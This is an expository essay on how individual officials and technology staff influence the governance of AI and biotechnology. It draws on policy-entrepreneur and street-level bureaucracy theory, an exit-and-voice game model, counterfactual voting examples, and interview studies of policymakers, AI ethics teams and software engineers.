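# How individual officials and company staff shape the governance of emerging technology

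## What counts as individual action and when one person can change an outcome

The governance of an emerging technology consists of the laws, standards, company policies and professional norms that limit the harm it can do. Artificial intelligence and biotechnology are common examples of emerging technologies today, and nuclear physics was one in the 1930s. People write and apply these rules. A civil servant drafts a clause, a political adviser decides whether the minister sees it, an engineer runs or skips a safety test, and a manager sets the product's release date. Officials (civil servants, political advisers, regulators and elected office-holders) do this work in government. Technologists, meaning the scientists, engineers and researchers who build the technology, do much of it in companies and laboratories.

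Political scientists and scholars of organisations have long disagreed about how much difference one such person makes. Some trace a rule, or the lack of one, to a particular person who pushed for it or blocked it. Others argue that the same pressures would have produced much the same result with anyone else in the post. Nobody can rerun events with a different person, so judging between these views depends a good deal on having a clear idea of when one person could change the outcome.

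### Individual action and its routes

Individual action means something that a person in a government or company post does, beyond what the post requires, to change how people govern a risk. This excludes an inspector who halts an unsafe trial because the regulations oblige her to. It also excludes a campaigner who turns the public against a technology, since he holds no such post, although he may achieve more than any inspector. An engineer whose careless bug delays a dangerous product doesn't count either, because she didn't intend the delay. The definition includes efforts to weaken governance as well as to strengthen it. It covers both an adviser who works late to kill a safety rule because she thinks it will hand the market to a rival country and a colleague who works late to save the rule.

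Suppose a health ministry is considering a rule that would make companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers' orders for dangerous sequences. The official who drafts the first text chooses between "must" and "should", and can also reframe the proposal, presenting it to the finance ministry as low-cost protection against a pandemic and to the trade ministry as a mark of quality for exporters. Once the rule exists, an inspector has discretion, the freedom that comes with the post to decide how the rule applies, such as which company to visit first or how thorough a check has to be.

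A biologist at one of the companies who thinks the checks are too weak can object to her manager. Social scientists call this voice, an attempt to change an organisation by speaking up while staying in it. She can also refuse to sign the compliance form. Another option is whistleblowing, which means reporting the danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. Or she can choose exit and leave, quietly or in public protest. She can do most of these things together with colleagues, which puts her in a much stronger position because a company can replace one biologist more easily than forty. Some routes can also be used more often than others, since an official can make small drafting choices every week for thirty years but can resign in protest only once.

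All of these actions start with a person, but the obstacles to them may lie elsewhere. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), an interview study of people who work on the governance of AI and biotechnology, uses a framework from earlier research on climate policy. The framework has three levels: micro (individual and interpersonal factors), meso (organisations and institutions) and macro (society, culture and the economy). The biologist's courage and her relations with her manager are micro-level factors, the company's bonus scheme is a meso-level factor, and a foreign competitor that sells DNA without any checks is a macro-level factor.

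### The counterfactual effect

To claim that a person mattered is to compare what happened with something that did not happen. The counterfactual effect puts the comparison into a formula:

counterfactual effect = P(outcome if the person acts) − P(outcome if the person stays silent or someone else holds the post)

P stands for probability. If the DNA rule has a 60% chance with a determined official supporting it and a 50% chance without her, her effect is 0.10, or ten percentage points. An adviser who cuts the rule's chance from 50% to 20% has an effect of −0.30. The size of the effect has little to do with credit. An official can write every word of a law and have an effect near zero if a colleague would have written nearly the same words.

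The second half of the formula contains two comparisons, which can lead to different conclusions. If the official had stayed in her post and kept quiet, perhaps nobody would have pushed for the rule. If someone else had held the post, that person might have pushed just as hard, or fought the rule. Someone deciding whether to speak up needs the first comparison, while the second matters more to someone deciding whether to take or leave the job.

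### Policy entrepreneurs and open windows

A policy entrepreneur is someone who uses their time and reputation to get a particular policy adopted. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of how issues gained and lost attention in Washington. His theory deals with ambiguity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as having more than one way to think about the same problem. Kingdon described three more or less separate streams. In the problem stream, problems compete for attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often for years and often without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel and swings in public mood.

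Occasionally the streams meet and a policy window opens. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), this requires that people pay close attention to a problem, that a workable solution exists, and that policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to choose it. The entrepreneur couples the streams by persuading people that this solution answers that problem and that now is the time to act. Attention tends to move to the next problem before anyone can design a response from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist already, and most windows close unused. This is why Kingdon remarked, in a line quoted in *Tips for policy success* on the policy blog Power to Persuade, that successful entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Attention alone is not enough, and *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review by the American think tank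 Brookings, counts an idea as successful only when it beats its competitors and becomes formal public policy.

Disasters create many opportunities to change policy. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues discuss "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or warn of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a given disaster will change the policy agenda in this way, and the policy that gets through may not be the obvious one. When the Covid-19 pandemic forced health bureaucracies in one country to coordinate more closely, policy entrepreneurs used the new arrangements to change treatment services for patients with drug addiction.

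Kingdon's theory predicts that a person matters only during short periods, and only if she has prepared for them. It is doubtful how much of the result is her doing. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, which implies that outcomes depend mostly on conditions they don't control. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, thinks this comparison fits large political systems best. In small ones, an entrepreneur can be more like Poseidon and move the water. People who work on a new technology in a small agency unit or on a technical committee may therefore have more influence than the surfer comparison suggests. The theory explains why somebody has to couple the streams, but not how much it matters who does it. If ten people are waiting for the same opportunity with much the same proposal, the effect of any one of them may be slight.

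### Discretion after the rule exists

Kingdon's entrepreneurs mostly work on rules that do not exist yet. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied how teachers, police officers, judges and welfare clerks in the United States apply existing rules. He argued that their decisions, and the routines they invent to manage their work, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, even when a legislature has decided who is entitled to a flat, a clerk decides whose application is processed.

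Managers cannot simply take this freedom away, according to Lipsky, partly because the work is too varied for instructions to cover, as when a police officer walks into a quarrel. The public also wants judgment as well as consistency, and expects a judge to consider the defendant's circumstances. More rules may even leave managers with less control. Where regulations are so long and contradictory that nobody could follow them all, staff choose which to follow. Lipsky mentions federal civil-rights compliance officers who had so many duties and so few resources that they could set their own priorities. Of his examples, this is probably the closest to a small regulator supervising a new technology.

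His case studies show that discretion can survive direct attempts to remove it. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule intended to integrate its housing projects racially, but the plan did not work. Under the rule, staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused all three went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to keep helping the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and stretched the provisions for exceptions. Files went missing, and staff could favour an applicant by finding the right file. Managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies.

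Doctors in the hospitals of the Veterans Administration, the federal agency for former soldiers, bent a rule so they could treat outpatients. The hospitals could treat outpatients only to prepare them for a planned admission, for example with blood tests before surgery, but very few patients on the pre-admission lists were ever admitted. When the agency finally allowed outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months. Its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73 in that time, and 51 patients moved straight from that list to the new programme. Lipsky infers that the doctors had been using the exception to provide ordinary outpatient care. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

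Lipsky recognised limits on what front-line staff can decide. Politicians and senior administrators still set benefit levels and eligibility rules, and some jobs, like traffic duty, leave little room for choice. His theory is also about the combined effect of many workers' decisions. A Boston clerk could change where one family lived, but it took a great many people to defeat the plan. The theory therefore predicts that a single official will have a large effect only where few others share the work, as when two people in a ministry handle every application to use a new technique. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky paid too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion of their own and whose decisions also shape how much their staff have.

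### Exit and voice

Unlike clerks who avoid a confrontation by quietly losing files, the people who interested the economist Albert Hirschman face one. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can either leave or stay and complain, and that loyalty makes them readier to complain. He also saw that departures can weaken the pressure from complaints. If the most demanding parents move their children out of a bad public school, its officials may welcome the drop in complaints.

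*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's verbal argument into a game between a citizen and a government that has taken something from her. The same structure fits an engineer whose company has dropped a safety check. Suppose the check is worth 1 to her and dropping it is worth 1 to the company. She can stay and say nothing, which gives her 0. She can leave, which gives her E, the value of her outside options compared with staying. Or she can object, which lowers her payoff by c because of the effort and risk. The company gains a further L as long as she stays.

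The game can be solved by starting from the last decision. If the engineer has objected and the company has ignored her, she leaves if E is above 0 and stays otherwise. The company anticipates this, so it has no reason to give in if she would stay. If she would leave, it gives in only if L, its payoff from restoring the check and keeping her, is greater than 1, its payoff from letting her go. The engineer anticipates the company's response when she decides at the start whether to object. A successful objection gives her 1 − c, so she prefers it to leaving at once if 1 − c is at least E.

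With the invented values E = 0.2, c = 0.3 and L = 1.5, the engineer objects, the company restores the check, and she ends up with 0.7. If L is only 0.8, the company would rather lose her than restore the check, so she leaves without objecting and gets 0.2. Now suppose L is 1.5 again but c is 0.9, perhaps because people who complain there never work in the industry again. The company would give in if she objected, but objecting would leave her with only 0.1, so she again leaves without objecting. An outsider sees the same quiet resignation in the last two cases, although in the second of them she could have changed the company's decision. If E is below zero, she stays and keeps quiet whatever L is.

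On this account, voice works only when the person could credibly leave and the organisation depends on her. Silence is also poor evidence about power. Clark and colleagues point to East Germany, where the lack of protest led most observers to think, until 1989, that the communist regime was stable and fairly independent of its citizens.

The game fits safety disputes badly in some ways. Both sides know all the numbers, so nobody objects in vain, as real employees often do. In the game, the company faces only one engineer, whereas a whistleblower brings in a regulator or a newspaper, which may harm the company whether or not the company needs her. People who object to a public danger may also care about more than what they stand to lose themselves.

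### Institutional entrepreneurs

An engineer who wins her argument restores one safety check. Making such checks normal across an industry is a bigger task, and sociologists of organisations call the people who attempt it institutional entrepreneurs. An "institution" here is a settled way of doing things, and a "field" is the set of organisations that share it. The idea goes back to Paul DiMaggio, who argued in 1988 that new institutions arise when organised actors with enough resources see them as a chance to realise interests they value highly.

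The theory begins with the puzzle of who can change a field they belong to, known as the paradox of embedded agency. Hardy and Maguire (2016), in *Institutional Entrepreneurship and Change in Fields*, explain it by comparing people at the centre of a field with people at its edge. Those at the centre have the power to change the field's habits, but the habits suit them and have shaped how they think. Those at the edge have more reason to want change and more exposure to other ideas, but lack the means to make anyone follow.

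The person who changes an outcome often has connections in more than one place. The chefs who created nouvelle cuisine had honours from the French state and praise from the Michelin guide, and many of them had also visited Japan and brought back ideas. In Canadian HIV/AIDS advocacy, the people who changed the field held positions that gave them standing with several groups, which let them bring those groups together. Hardy and Maguire favour explanations of this kind. On their reading of the research, power belongs to a position within a field, and a person exercises it only while occupying that position. Similarly, Battilana (2011) studied 93 change projects by clinical managers in Britain's National Health Service and found that managers' social position, in the profession and in the organisation, affected how likely they were to start a change that broke with established practice. This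 finding concerns who attempts such changes and does not show who succeeds.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to technology companies. It describes staff who work on AI ethics as "ethics entrepreneurs" who try to close the gap between stated policy and practice, known as decoupling. These staff have to convince colleagues first that the organisation is failing at something, and then that their remedy is the right one.

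Scholars disagree about which conditions help institutional entrepreneurs. Many expect them to appear when a field is uncertain and people are looking for a way out. The sociologist Jens Beckert argued the opposite, that people deliberately break rules when their situation is fairly certain, because only then can they work out whether the change will benefit them. The evidence is also a problem, because an institutional entrepreneur is by definition someone to whom others attribute a new institution, and a researcher who starts from a successful change and looks for its author will generally find one. Hardy and Maguire complain that heroic portraits persist even in research intended to study the process.

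### The structural view

If power belongs to positions, the people who hold them may hardly matter. The structural view is that incentives and competition determine outcomes and people are replaceable. Organisations choose whom they hire and promote, so someone likely to object seldom reaches a post where the objection would count. Anyone who does reach one inherits the previous holder's budget, deadlines and election calendar. If she persuades her company or country to hold back, a rival that goes ahead takes the business or the strategic advantage. On this view, the difference between the two probabilities in the formula is close to zero.

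There are good reasons to think that structural forces limit what individuals can change. Nathan and Hyams list economic and strategic competition as obstacles at the macro level, and list no opportunities at that level. The climate research from which they took their three levels found that even well-meaning senior decision-makers struggle to change much while keeping their positions. Petridou and colleagues observe that policy researchers often bring in individuals only to explain what structural factors have not. This is weak evidence of individual influence, because the unexplained part may be due to luck or to a structural cause that nobody measured.

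But a person is replaceable only if someone else is available who has the same skills and would make the same choice, and there may be no such person. Lipsky's book blames the structure of the work for most of what goes wrong in public services, yet he worried that conscientious staff who quit would leave their clients to people who cared less. That worry makes sense only if people in the same post can behave differently. The structural view is also better at explaining why a country ends up with a rule than at explaining the rule's timing or details, and with a fast-moving technology a three-year delay may be most of what matters. Nathan and Hyams distinguish risks that policymakers neglect almost by accident, because they have too much else to do, from risks they neglect because governments or companies are competing. Structural arguments are much stronger for the second kind.

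### A committee of five

One person's effect on an outcome depends on what everyone else does. In an invented example, five people, including Ana, vote on the DNA rule, which passes if at least three approve. The other four vote independently, and each approves with probability p. Ana's vote decides the outcome only if the others split two to two. That can happen in six ways, so the probability is 6p²(1 − p)².

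If p is 0.5, Ana's vote decides the outcome with probability 0.375. This is her counterfactual effect, the difference between the rule's probability of passing if she approves (0.6875) and if she does not (0.3125). If p is 0.9, her vote decides with a probability of only about 0.05, because the rule will almost certainly pass without her. The probability is the same if p is 0.1, because the rule will almost certainly fail even if she approves.

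So far the comparison is between Ana approving and Ana abstaining, which counts as a failure to approve. If she is compared instead with a substitute who would approve half the time, her effect at p = 0.5 halves to about 0.19. If the substitute would approve nine times in ten, it drops to about 0.04. This illustrates the structural argument that someone can hold a decisive vote and still make little difference if whoever took her seat would vote the same way.

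One person's vote therefore matters most while opinion is unsettled. An interviewee told Nathan and Hyams much the same about policy work, where one can rarely make a difference once "political positions have already crystallised". The exception is a veto point, a place in a decision process where one person or body can stop a proposal. Someone with a veto has the largest effect when nearly everyone else supports the proposal. Suppose the rule needs three approvals and Ana's must be one of them. If each of the others is 50% likely to approve, her refusal reduces the chance of passing from 69% to zero. If each is 90% likely to approve, her refusal reduces it from more than 99% to zero.

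The assumption that people vote independently leaves out persuasion, which is how most individual action works. If Ana speaks first and raises each colleague's probability of approving from 0.5 to 0.7, the rule passes with probability 0.92, compared with 0.31 if she keeps quiet and abstains. This difference of 0.60 is well above what her vote alone could achieve. If each colleague's probability of approving is already 0.9, her speech can add hardly anything.

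It also leaves out pressures that the members share. Suppose the other four take their lead from the minister, who is equally likely to be for or against the rule. Each approves with probability 0.9 if the minister is in favour and 0.1 if the minister is against. Over many votes each colleague approves half the time, so the committee looks as open as it did in the first case. Yet the chance that Ana's vote decides is about 0.05 whichever way the minister leans, and she would do better to try to influence whoever briefs the minister.

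## What officials say about their own influence

Nathan and Hyams asked people who brief ministers how much influence they have over the governance of AI and biotechnology. They also wanted to know how policymakers see global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of ruin to all or a large part of humanity, and whether the obstacles to governing such risks lie in the basic structure of politics or in something easier to change.

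### Sixteen interviews

From late 2019 into 2020, the researchers interviewed 16 people. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. Not all of them dealt directly with catastrophic risks. The researchers started with trusted contacts and organisations they approached themselves, then found more people through these (snowballing). This got them interviews with some very senior policymakers, but it probably also favoured people who were already interested in the researchers' subject.

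Each interview lasted between thirty and eighty minutes, with open questions about the person's work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance dealt with them, and what stood in the way. Nathan and Hyams labelled passages in the transcripts with codes, changed the codes as they read, and grouped them into themes. For example, they put remarks about the "brand" of global catastrophic risk under a code for language, then under a broader one for policymakers' norms, and finally into a theme called influence. The other themes were scepticism, realism and governance outside government. A study like this can show the range of views that officials hold but not how many officials hold them, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim otherwise.

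### Little faith in the system

The interviewees were pessimistic about existing governance. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". A few months earlier, a senior government adviser had predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something happened, as the United States rethought its security only after 11 September 2001.

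Interviewees gave realist explanations for weak governance. Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because politicians treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. International civil servants respond to their member states' mandates, the news cycle and rival agencies with bigger budgets. The director of one non-governmental organisation worried that regulating a technology may simply drive businesses to other countries. But most interviewees did not attribute weak governance to power politics alone. One, who had moved from government research to civil society, compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" and thought they mainly lacked time.

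Several officials distrusted grand designs. The health-security lead expected turf battles to wreck any new system, however well designed. Nathan and Hyams call this a Burkean mood, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of revolutionary schemes, and they found it mostly among people dealing with specific problems day to day. An official who blocks an ambitious safety proposal may therefore care about the risk but think that extending something that already works is more likely to succeed.

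Interviewees placed much of their hope in arrangements outside government, such as codes of conduct, technical standards and conditions set by investors or research funders. One biotechnology expert wanted new bodies just below the regulators to connect them with scientists. Interviewees did not mention commissions for future generations or similar reforms of their own institutions, though academics often propose them.

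### Choosing the words early

Many of the examples of individual influence concern language. The health-security lead described a health ministry official who asks the treasury for money for "preparedness". Budget officials have no standard definition of the word, and they want to know what it means and what the return is. An official who can put the request in the treasury's terms has a better chance of getting the money.

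The interviewees also thought that timing matters, because someone who masters the vocabulary of a new issue early can affect how others discuss it later. One interviewee with high-level UN experience talked to many bright people who might end up advising governments or sovereign wealth funds, and thought that slightly changing how one of them saw the world could redirect tens of billions of dollars. The interviewee said this might be the most influential thing they ever did, "but I'll never know". The same person had said they were no longer surprised by member states' control over the UN's mandates and money.

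Interviewees disagreed about the phrase "global catastrophic risk". One said it scared senior leaders, who would think it too far-fetched, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to what officials already knew. Another hoped to use the phrase with a four-star general in three to five years without looking like a "doomsday prepper". That hope has partly come true, since the research organisation RAND (2024) worked for the US Department of Homeland Security under a task order called "Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment". This shows that the phrase had become acceptable in at least one large department, but it doesn't show who made it acceptable.

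Nathan and Hyams suspect that familiar terms such as risk assessment and foresight work better with officials, but that the more alarming label may raise public awareness more.

Words and projects can also become harder to drop over time. Asked why states, which are usually short-sighted, had ever agreed to the International Health Regulations, the health-security lead answered that people naturally concentrate on whatever is in front of them. Once a project has staff and a budget, it is harder to cancel, so a small early push could have effects long after the person who made it has left the job.

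### The congressional staffer

An interviewee who works to influence American legislators gave the most concrete example. A high-ranking aide to a member of Congress had been persuaded that certain aspects of global catastrophic risk deserved more attention. The interviewee helped the aide make a small change to the wording of a directive so that a significant amount of money would go to ethics research on the subject. The interviewee said that the member of Congress "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues".

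The member's indifference probably helped, because it gave the aide the kind of discretion Lipsky found among welfare clerks, but over a budget instead of a single family's flat. The aide only had to change the wording of a directive that was already on its way, not win a public argument or start a new programme.

It is harder to say how much difference either person made. If the change needed both the advocate's help and the aide's position, each had a counterfactual effect equal to the whole change, and adding the two effects would count it twice. If other aides were already pressing for similar wording, each may have had almost no effect. The story comes from the advocate, so the aide's version is missing, and Nathan and Hyams give no name, date or sum. Omitting these details protects the people involved, but it means nobody can check whether the money arrived or whether the research reduced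 any risk.

### Neglected topics and entrenched competition

Nathan and Hyams sorted what they had heard into obstacles and opportunities at the micro, meso and macro levels:

| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | No new ones | Individual action; help for non-governmental organisations |
| Meso | Short-term incentives; policy language; reform momentum; marginalised topics | Policy language; reform momentum; (institutional reforms) |
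| Macro | Economic competition; strategic competition | Not applicable |

Language and momentum appear on both sides because they can stall a topic as well as advance it. Brackets mark reforms that interviewees did not bring up on their own.

The table lists no opportunities at the macro level because the authors reason that any change would have to start with a person or an institution, so they count it at one of the other levels. They did not find that competition between states never helps. At the micro level, "no new obstacles" means none beyond those that earlier research had identified. The interviews do contain remarks that sound like individual obstacles, such as the one about the uninterested member of Congress, or another interviewee's complaint that many scientists "don't want to be bothered". People describing their own profession also have little reason to name themselves as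 the problem.

Nathan and Hyams draw on the table to distinguish accidental neglect from neglect caused by competition. When a topic has simply dropped off the agenda, nobody powerful would lose much if someone dealt with it, so a single person can bring it back, as the aide apparently did. Where companies or armed forces are competing, or elections reward quick results, powerful people have reasons to resist, and good drafting is unlikely to overcome their resistance. Nathan and Hyams think progress in these cases probably needs broader support from politicians or voters. Similarly, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge advises that some political systems may need structural reform, but that public administrations can make progress without waiting for it.

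The distinction is plausible, and it fits the committee example, in which one vote counted most while opinion was unsettled. Individuals can still matter for major risks, since a neglected risk can be enormous. Pandemic preparedness, for example, lacked attention and money just before Covid-19. The boundary is blurred, however. The paper places officials' short-term incentives at the meso level, where individuals have some room to act, but counts electoral pressure, which often creates those incentives, among the entrenched problems. Topics can also cross the boundary. A technology that earns nothing has few defenders but gains many once it is profitable or useful in war, so individuals may have only a limited time to influence how it is governed.

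### Climate decision-makers who knew and did not act

Climate policy is a useful comparison because most senior people in the field have long known about the risk. Rickards, Wiseman and Kashima (2014), in *Barriers to effective climate change mitigation*, reviewed research from several disciplines on senior decision-makers in Western governments and multinational corporations to find out what keeps those who accept the science from taking decisive action. They concluded that these decision-makers focus on their immediate professional surroundings, worrying about their reputation among peers, their relations with competitors and the current quarter's finances. The decision-makers also mix mostly with one another, which narrows their view of the world.

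The review includes many obstacles at the individual level, but the AI and biotechnology interviews added no new ones. Decision-makers' academic training, political worldview and attitude to risk affect whether they act. Outside researchers can say this about a minister more easily than the minister can. But the review also has a weakness, because Rickards and Wiseman noted in *Out of the shadows*, a talk about the project, that there was little critical empirical research on senior decision-makers.

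In the same talk they observed that driving a major change is hard but hijacking someone else's is easy, which is more or less what the congressional aide did. They also thought that the constraints decision-makers feel most are often the most local ones, and that these people can shape the system as well as respond to it. Some of them may therefore have more power than they believe. Even so, the climate case suggests that informing officials may not be enough, since an aide can persuade her boss that a risk is real and the boss may still do nothing.

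### Feeling powerful

In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) asked about personal influence more directly, sending questionnaires to 12 decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society in North America and Europe. They use "levers of power" to mean the ways a person can affect how an institution responds to events. They list thirteen, including regulators, professional norms, personal channels and labels. They think labels have high potential for impact, which agrees with what the earlier interviewees said about language.

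Mackenzie and colleagues write that most respondents feel empowered, both within their roles and in their ability to change their organisations. Their paper presents ten fictional personas made from real answers, though the abstract gives the number as twelve, and several don't fit this finding very well. "Cameron", a senator, has little influence over the people he works with and describes change in the senate as slow. "Alex", who develops policy options at an AI research institute, reports minimal influence there. "Jaime", a public servant in AI policy, and "Harper", a company executive, take no part in drawing up rules.

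Perhaps these people feel in charge of their own work but cannot change the rules around it. The selection also matters, because the researchers chose respondents who held considerable power. Yet those with relatively less power reported feeling about as empowered as the rest. If that finding is right, feeling empowered is a poor guide to power. The answers about access are no more reliable. Almost everyone said that stakeholders could contact them, but the researchers judged that the general public could not reach most of them. Jaime said that stakeholders could make contact after pleading with the researchers not to publish anything that might identify him or her.

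In a more recent study, officials talked mostly about the limits of their influence. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026. The council can only advise. "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates," said one member, who added that the staff expected to carry out the plan were overwhelmed. The researchers compared the interviews with the state's documents, which support the members' account of their limited influence. Two bills with enforcement provisions had been stuck in committee since 2025. The state's own rules tell agencies to notify people affected by its AI systems, but give those people no enforceable rights.

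The council members had some influence over the plan itself. One described how trust became "a framework for policy", which again suggests that a well-chosen word can organise a document. The same member believed that the first states to organise would win, so competition, an obstacle in the earlier interviews, gave these officials a reason to hurry. Gaikwad and colleagues think that competition also favoured measures that the governor's side could adopt quickly over binding rights, which needed legislation.

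### How far to believe them

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguished three ways to measure influence on policy: tracing how a decision came about, asking people to say who influenced it, and comparing the result with what each side wanted. Asking is the easiest method, but it is least reliable when people rate themselves. Lyons, McKay and Reifler, in *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, studied lobbyists in the United States and found that high-status lobbyists were the most likely to overrate their success. Officials are under less pressure than lobbyists to advertise their victories, but many of the people in these interviews were senior, and the advocate in the staffer story was doing something close to lobbying.

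Recruiting interviewees through trusted contacts can also skew the sample. In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, a companion study of 15 AI and biotechnology researchers, Nathan and Hyams (2022) noticed that interviewees often presented themselves as exceptions among colleagues who cared little about policy. Nathan and Hyams suggested that either the interviewees misjudged their colleagues or the study had attracted the people most willing to talk about policy. The sample of officials could be skewed in the same way, because those who tried to change a directive and failed, or who gave up and left for another field, are less likely to be recommended by other interviewees.

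The interviews with policymakers also contain less evidence of influence than the theme's prominence suggests. Nathan and Hyams say that most interviewees described ways they had improved some part of governance or could do so. The evidence they quote for this comes from five numbered interviewees and the advocate, some of whom had left government or never worked there. All the examples are of people doing good. Officials who had used the same kind of influence to quietly stop a safety rule would have had less reason to mention it to researchers who study catastrophes.

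Officials may also understate their influence by forgetting small drafting choices that turned out to matter, and the interviewee who expected never to know the effect of a conversation was probably right. A better test of the staffer story, at least, would be to compare successive drafts of the directive, interview the aide separately from the advocate, and find out whether anyone else in Congress had asked for the same money.

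## What technologists say happens when they raise concerns

Officials who want a safety rule can sometimes write it into a draft themselves, but technologists who think a product will do harm usually have to persuade whoever controls its budget and release date. In 2023, Ali and colleagues interviewed staff whose job was to make AI products more ethical about how this went, and Widder, Zhen and colleagues, in *It's about power*, asked software engineers of all kinds to describe whatever had troubled them at work. Both studies found that people saw problems clearly but often could do little about them. Later surveys have had more mixed results.

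### Ethics staff without authority

Ali and colleagues carried out 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of "responsible AI" teams at firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Many technology companies had by then published ethical principles and released tools for checking whether a model treats different groups fairly, and the researchers wanted to know what became of these commitments inside the firms.

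Ali and colleagues draw on the idea of decoupling, a gap between stated policy and daily practice, or between practice and its purpose. Sociologists developed the idea to explain why organisations under outside pressure adopt reforms that leave their main work unchanged. A school principal, for example, can announce a new teaching policy but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the school may play down the results that would show whether pupils learn more. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is a likely case of a gap between practice and purpose, partly because the results are so hard to measure.

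Few colleagues were openly hostile, and product teams mostly told ethics staff that they were happy to help. But the ethics staff usually could not order a change, had no money for things like relabelling a dataset, and had no fixed stage of development when a review had to happen. Getting teams to act on a review took networking and persuasion well beyond their job of reviewing products. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a team so that the right people were in the room when he presented his results. (All names are pseudonyms.) Ethics staff spent their time on interested teams and sometimes gave up on the others.

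Whether anyone fixed a problem could thus depend on who happened to be working on the product. This is evidence that individuals matter, at least for single features, but they mattered because the companies had no rules for deciding such cases. At a few companies, teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve sensitive products. Interviewees who had worked with such a process usually liked it because it could catch problems that less experienced staff would miss.

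A director called Siva, who worked outside the ethics teams, argued for leaving things as they were. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because a small team cannot audit every product and each product team has its own standards and launch reviews. He added that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. His confidence looks misplaced, since academics had repeatedly criticised that part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he was right that a few reviewers cannot look at everything. The researchers also informally questioned product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics team at their company.

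### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided whether there was time for a fairness test before launch. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training the model, when addressing a serious objection would mean missing the launch date. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if teams asked for advice much earlier. Other interviewees had found that suggestions made at the design stage could still change a product's direction.

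Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had no comparable number. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept favouring engagement. The company apparently didn't require proof that more engagement was harmless. Some product teams also feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate, although Dave had not found this in practice. When ethics staff offered engineers a tool for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score they needed, and often there was no clear answer.

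Frequent reorganisations made all this harder. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. People who rely on persuasion probably suffer more from a reorganisation than people with formal authority, because it breaks up the relationships they depend on.

Some ethics staff made more progress by presenting ethics as product quality. Kate, who had worked in several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Officials do much the same when they describe pandemic preparedness in the treasury's terms. The tactic suits harms that are also product defects, such as a model that fails for some customers. It helps much less when the product does exactly what the company wants, and several interviewees described cases where the right solution was not to use AI for the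 feature.

Raising problems was also risky for whoever did it. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to eventually discover a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with nothing to protect him. He left before he had anything to report, so outsiders would have seen an ordinary change of job. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, and Ayesha, a Black doctoral student, said that the people most committed to the work tended to come from those groups. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

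### What software engineers did

Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited through social media, programming forums and a developers' meetup, and did not define "ethical". Seventeen people wrote about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about the surveillance of workers or citizens. At the time, only one interviewee worked for one of the largest technology companies, and many of the others were contractors or wrote software for firms in other industries.

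The response to a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer described two cases with opposite results. In the first, he noticed an error that affected the safety of construction cranes. Several crane accidents had recently made the news, and his colleagues were nervous. The company investigated and traced the error to a data entry mistake. In the second, he had to write software that rounded down the coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for properties close to the boundary so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

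Since the same person objected both times, courage and skill probably don't explain the difference. The crane error threatened something his company was already anxious to protect, while the client had no interest in the insurance fix. Some concerns are even harder to fix. An engineer at a payday lender never raised his objection to the business model, because that would in effect have meant asking the founders to close the company.

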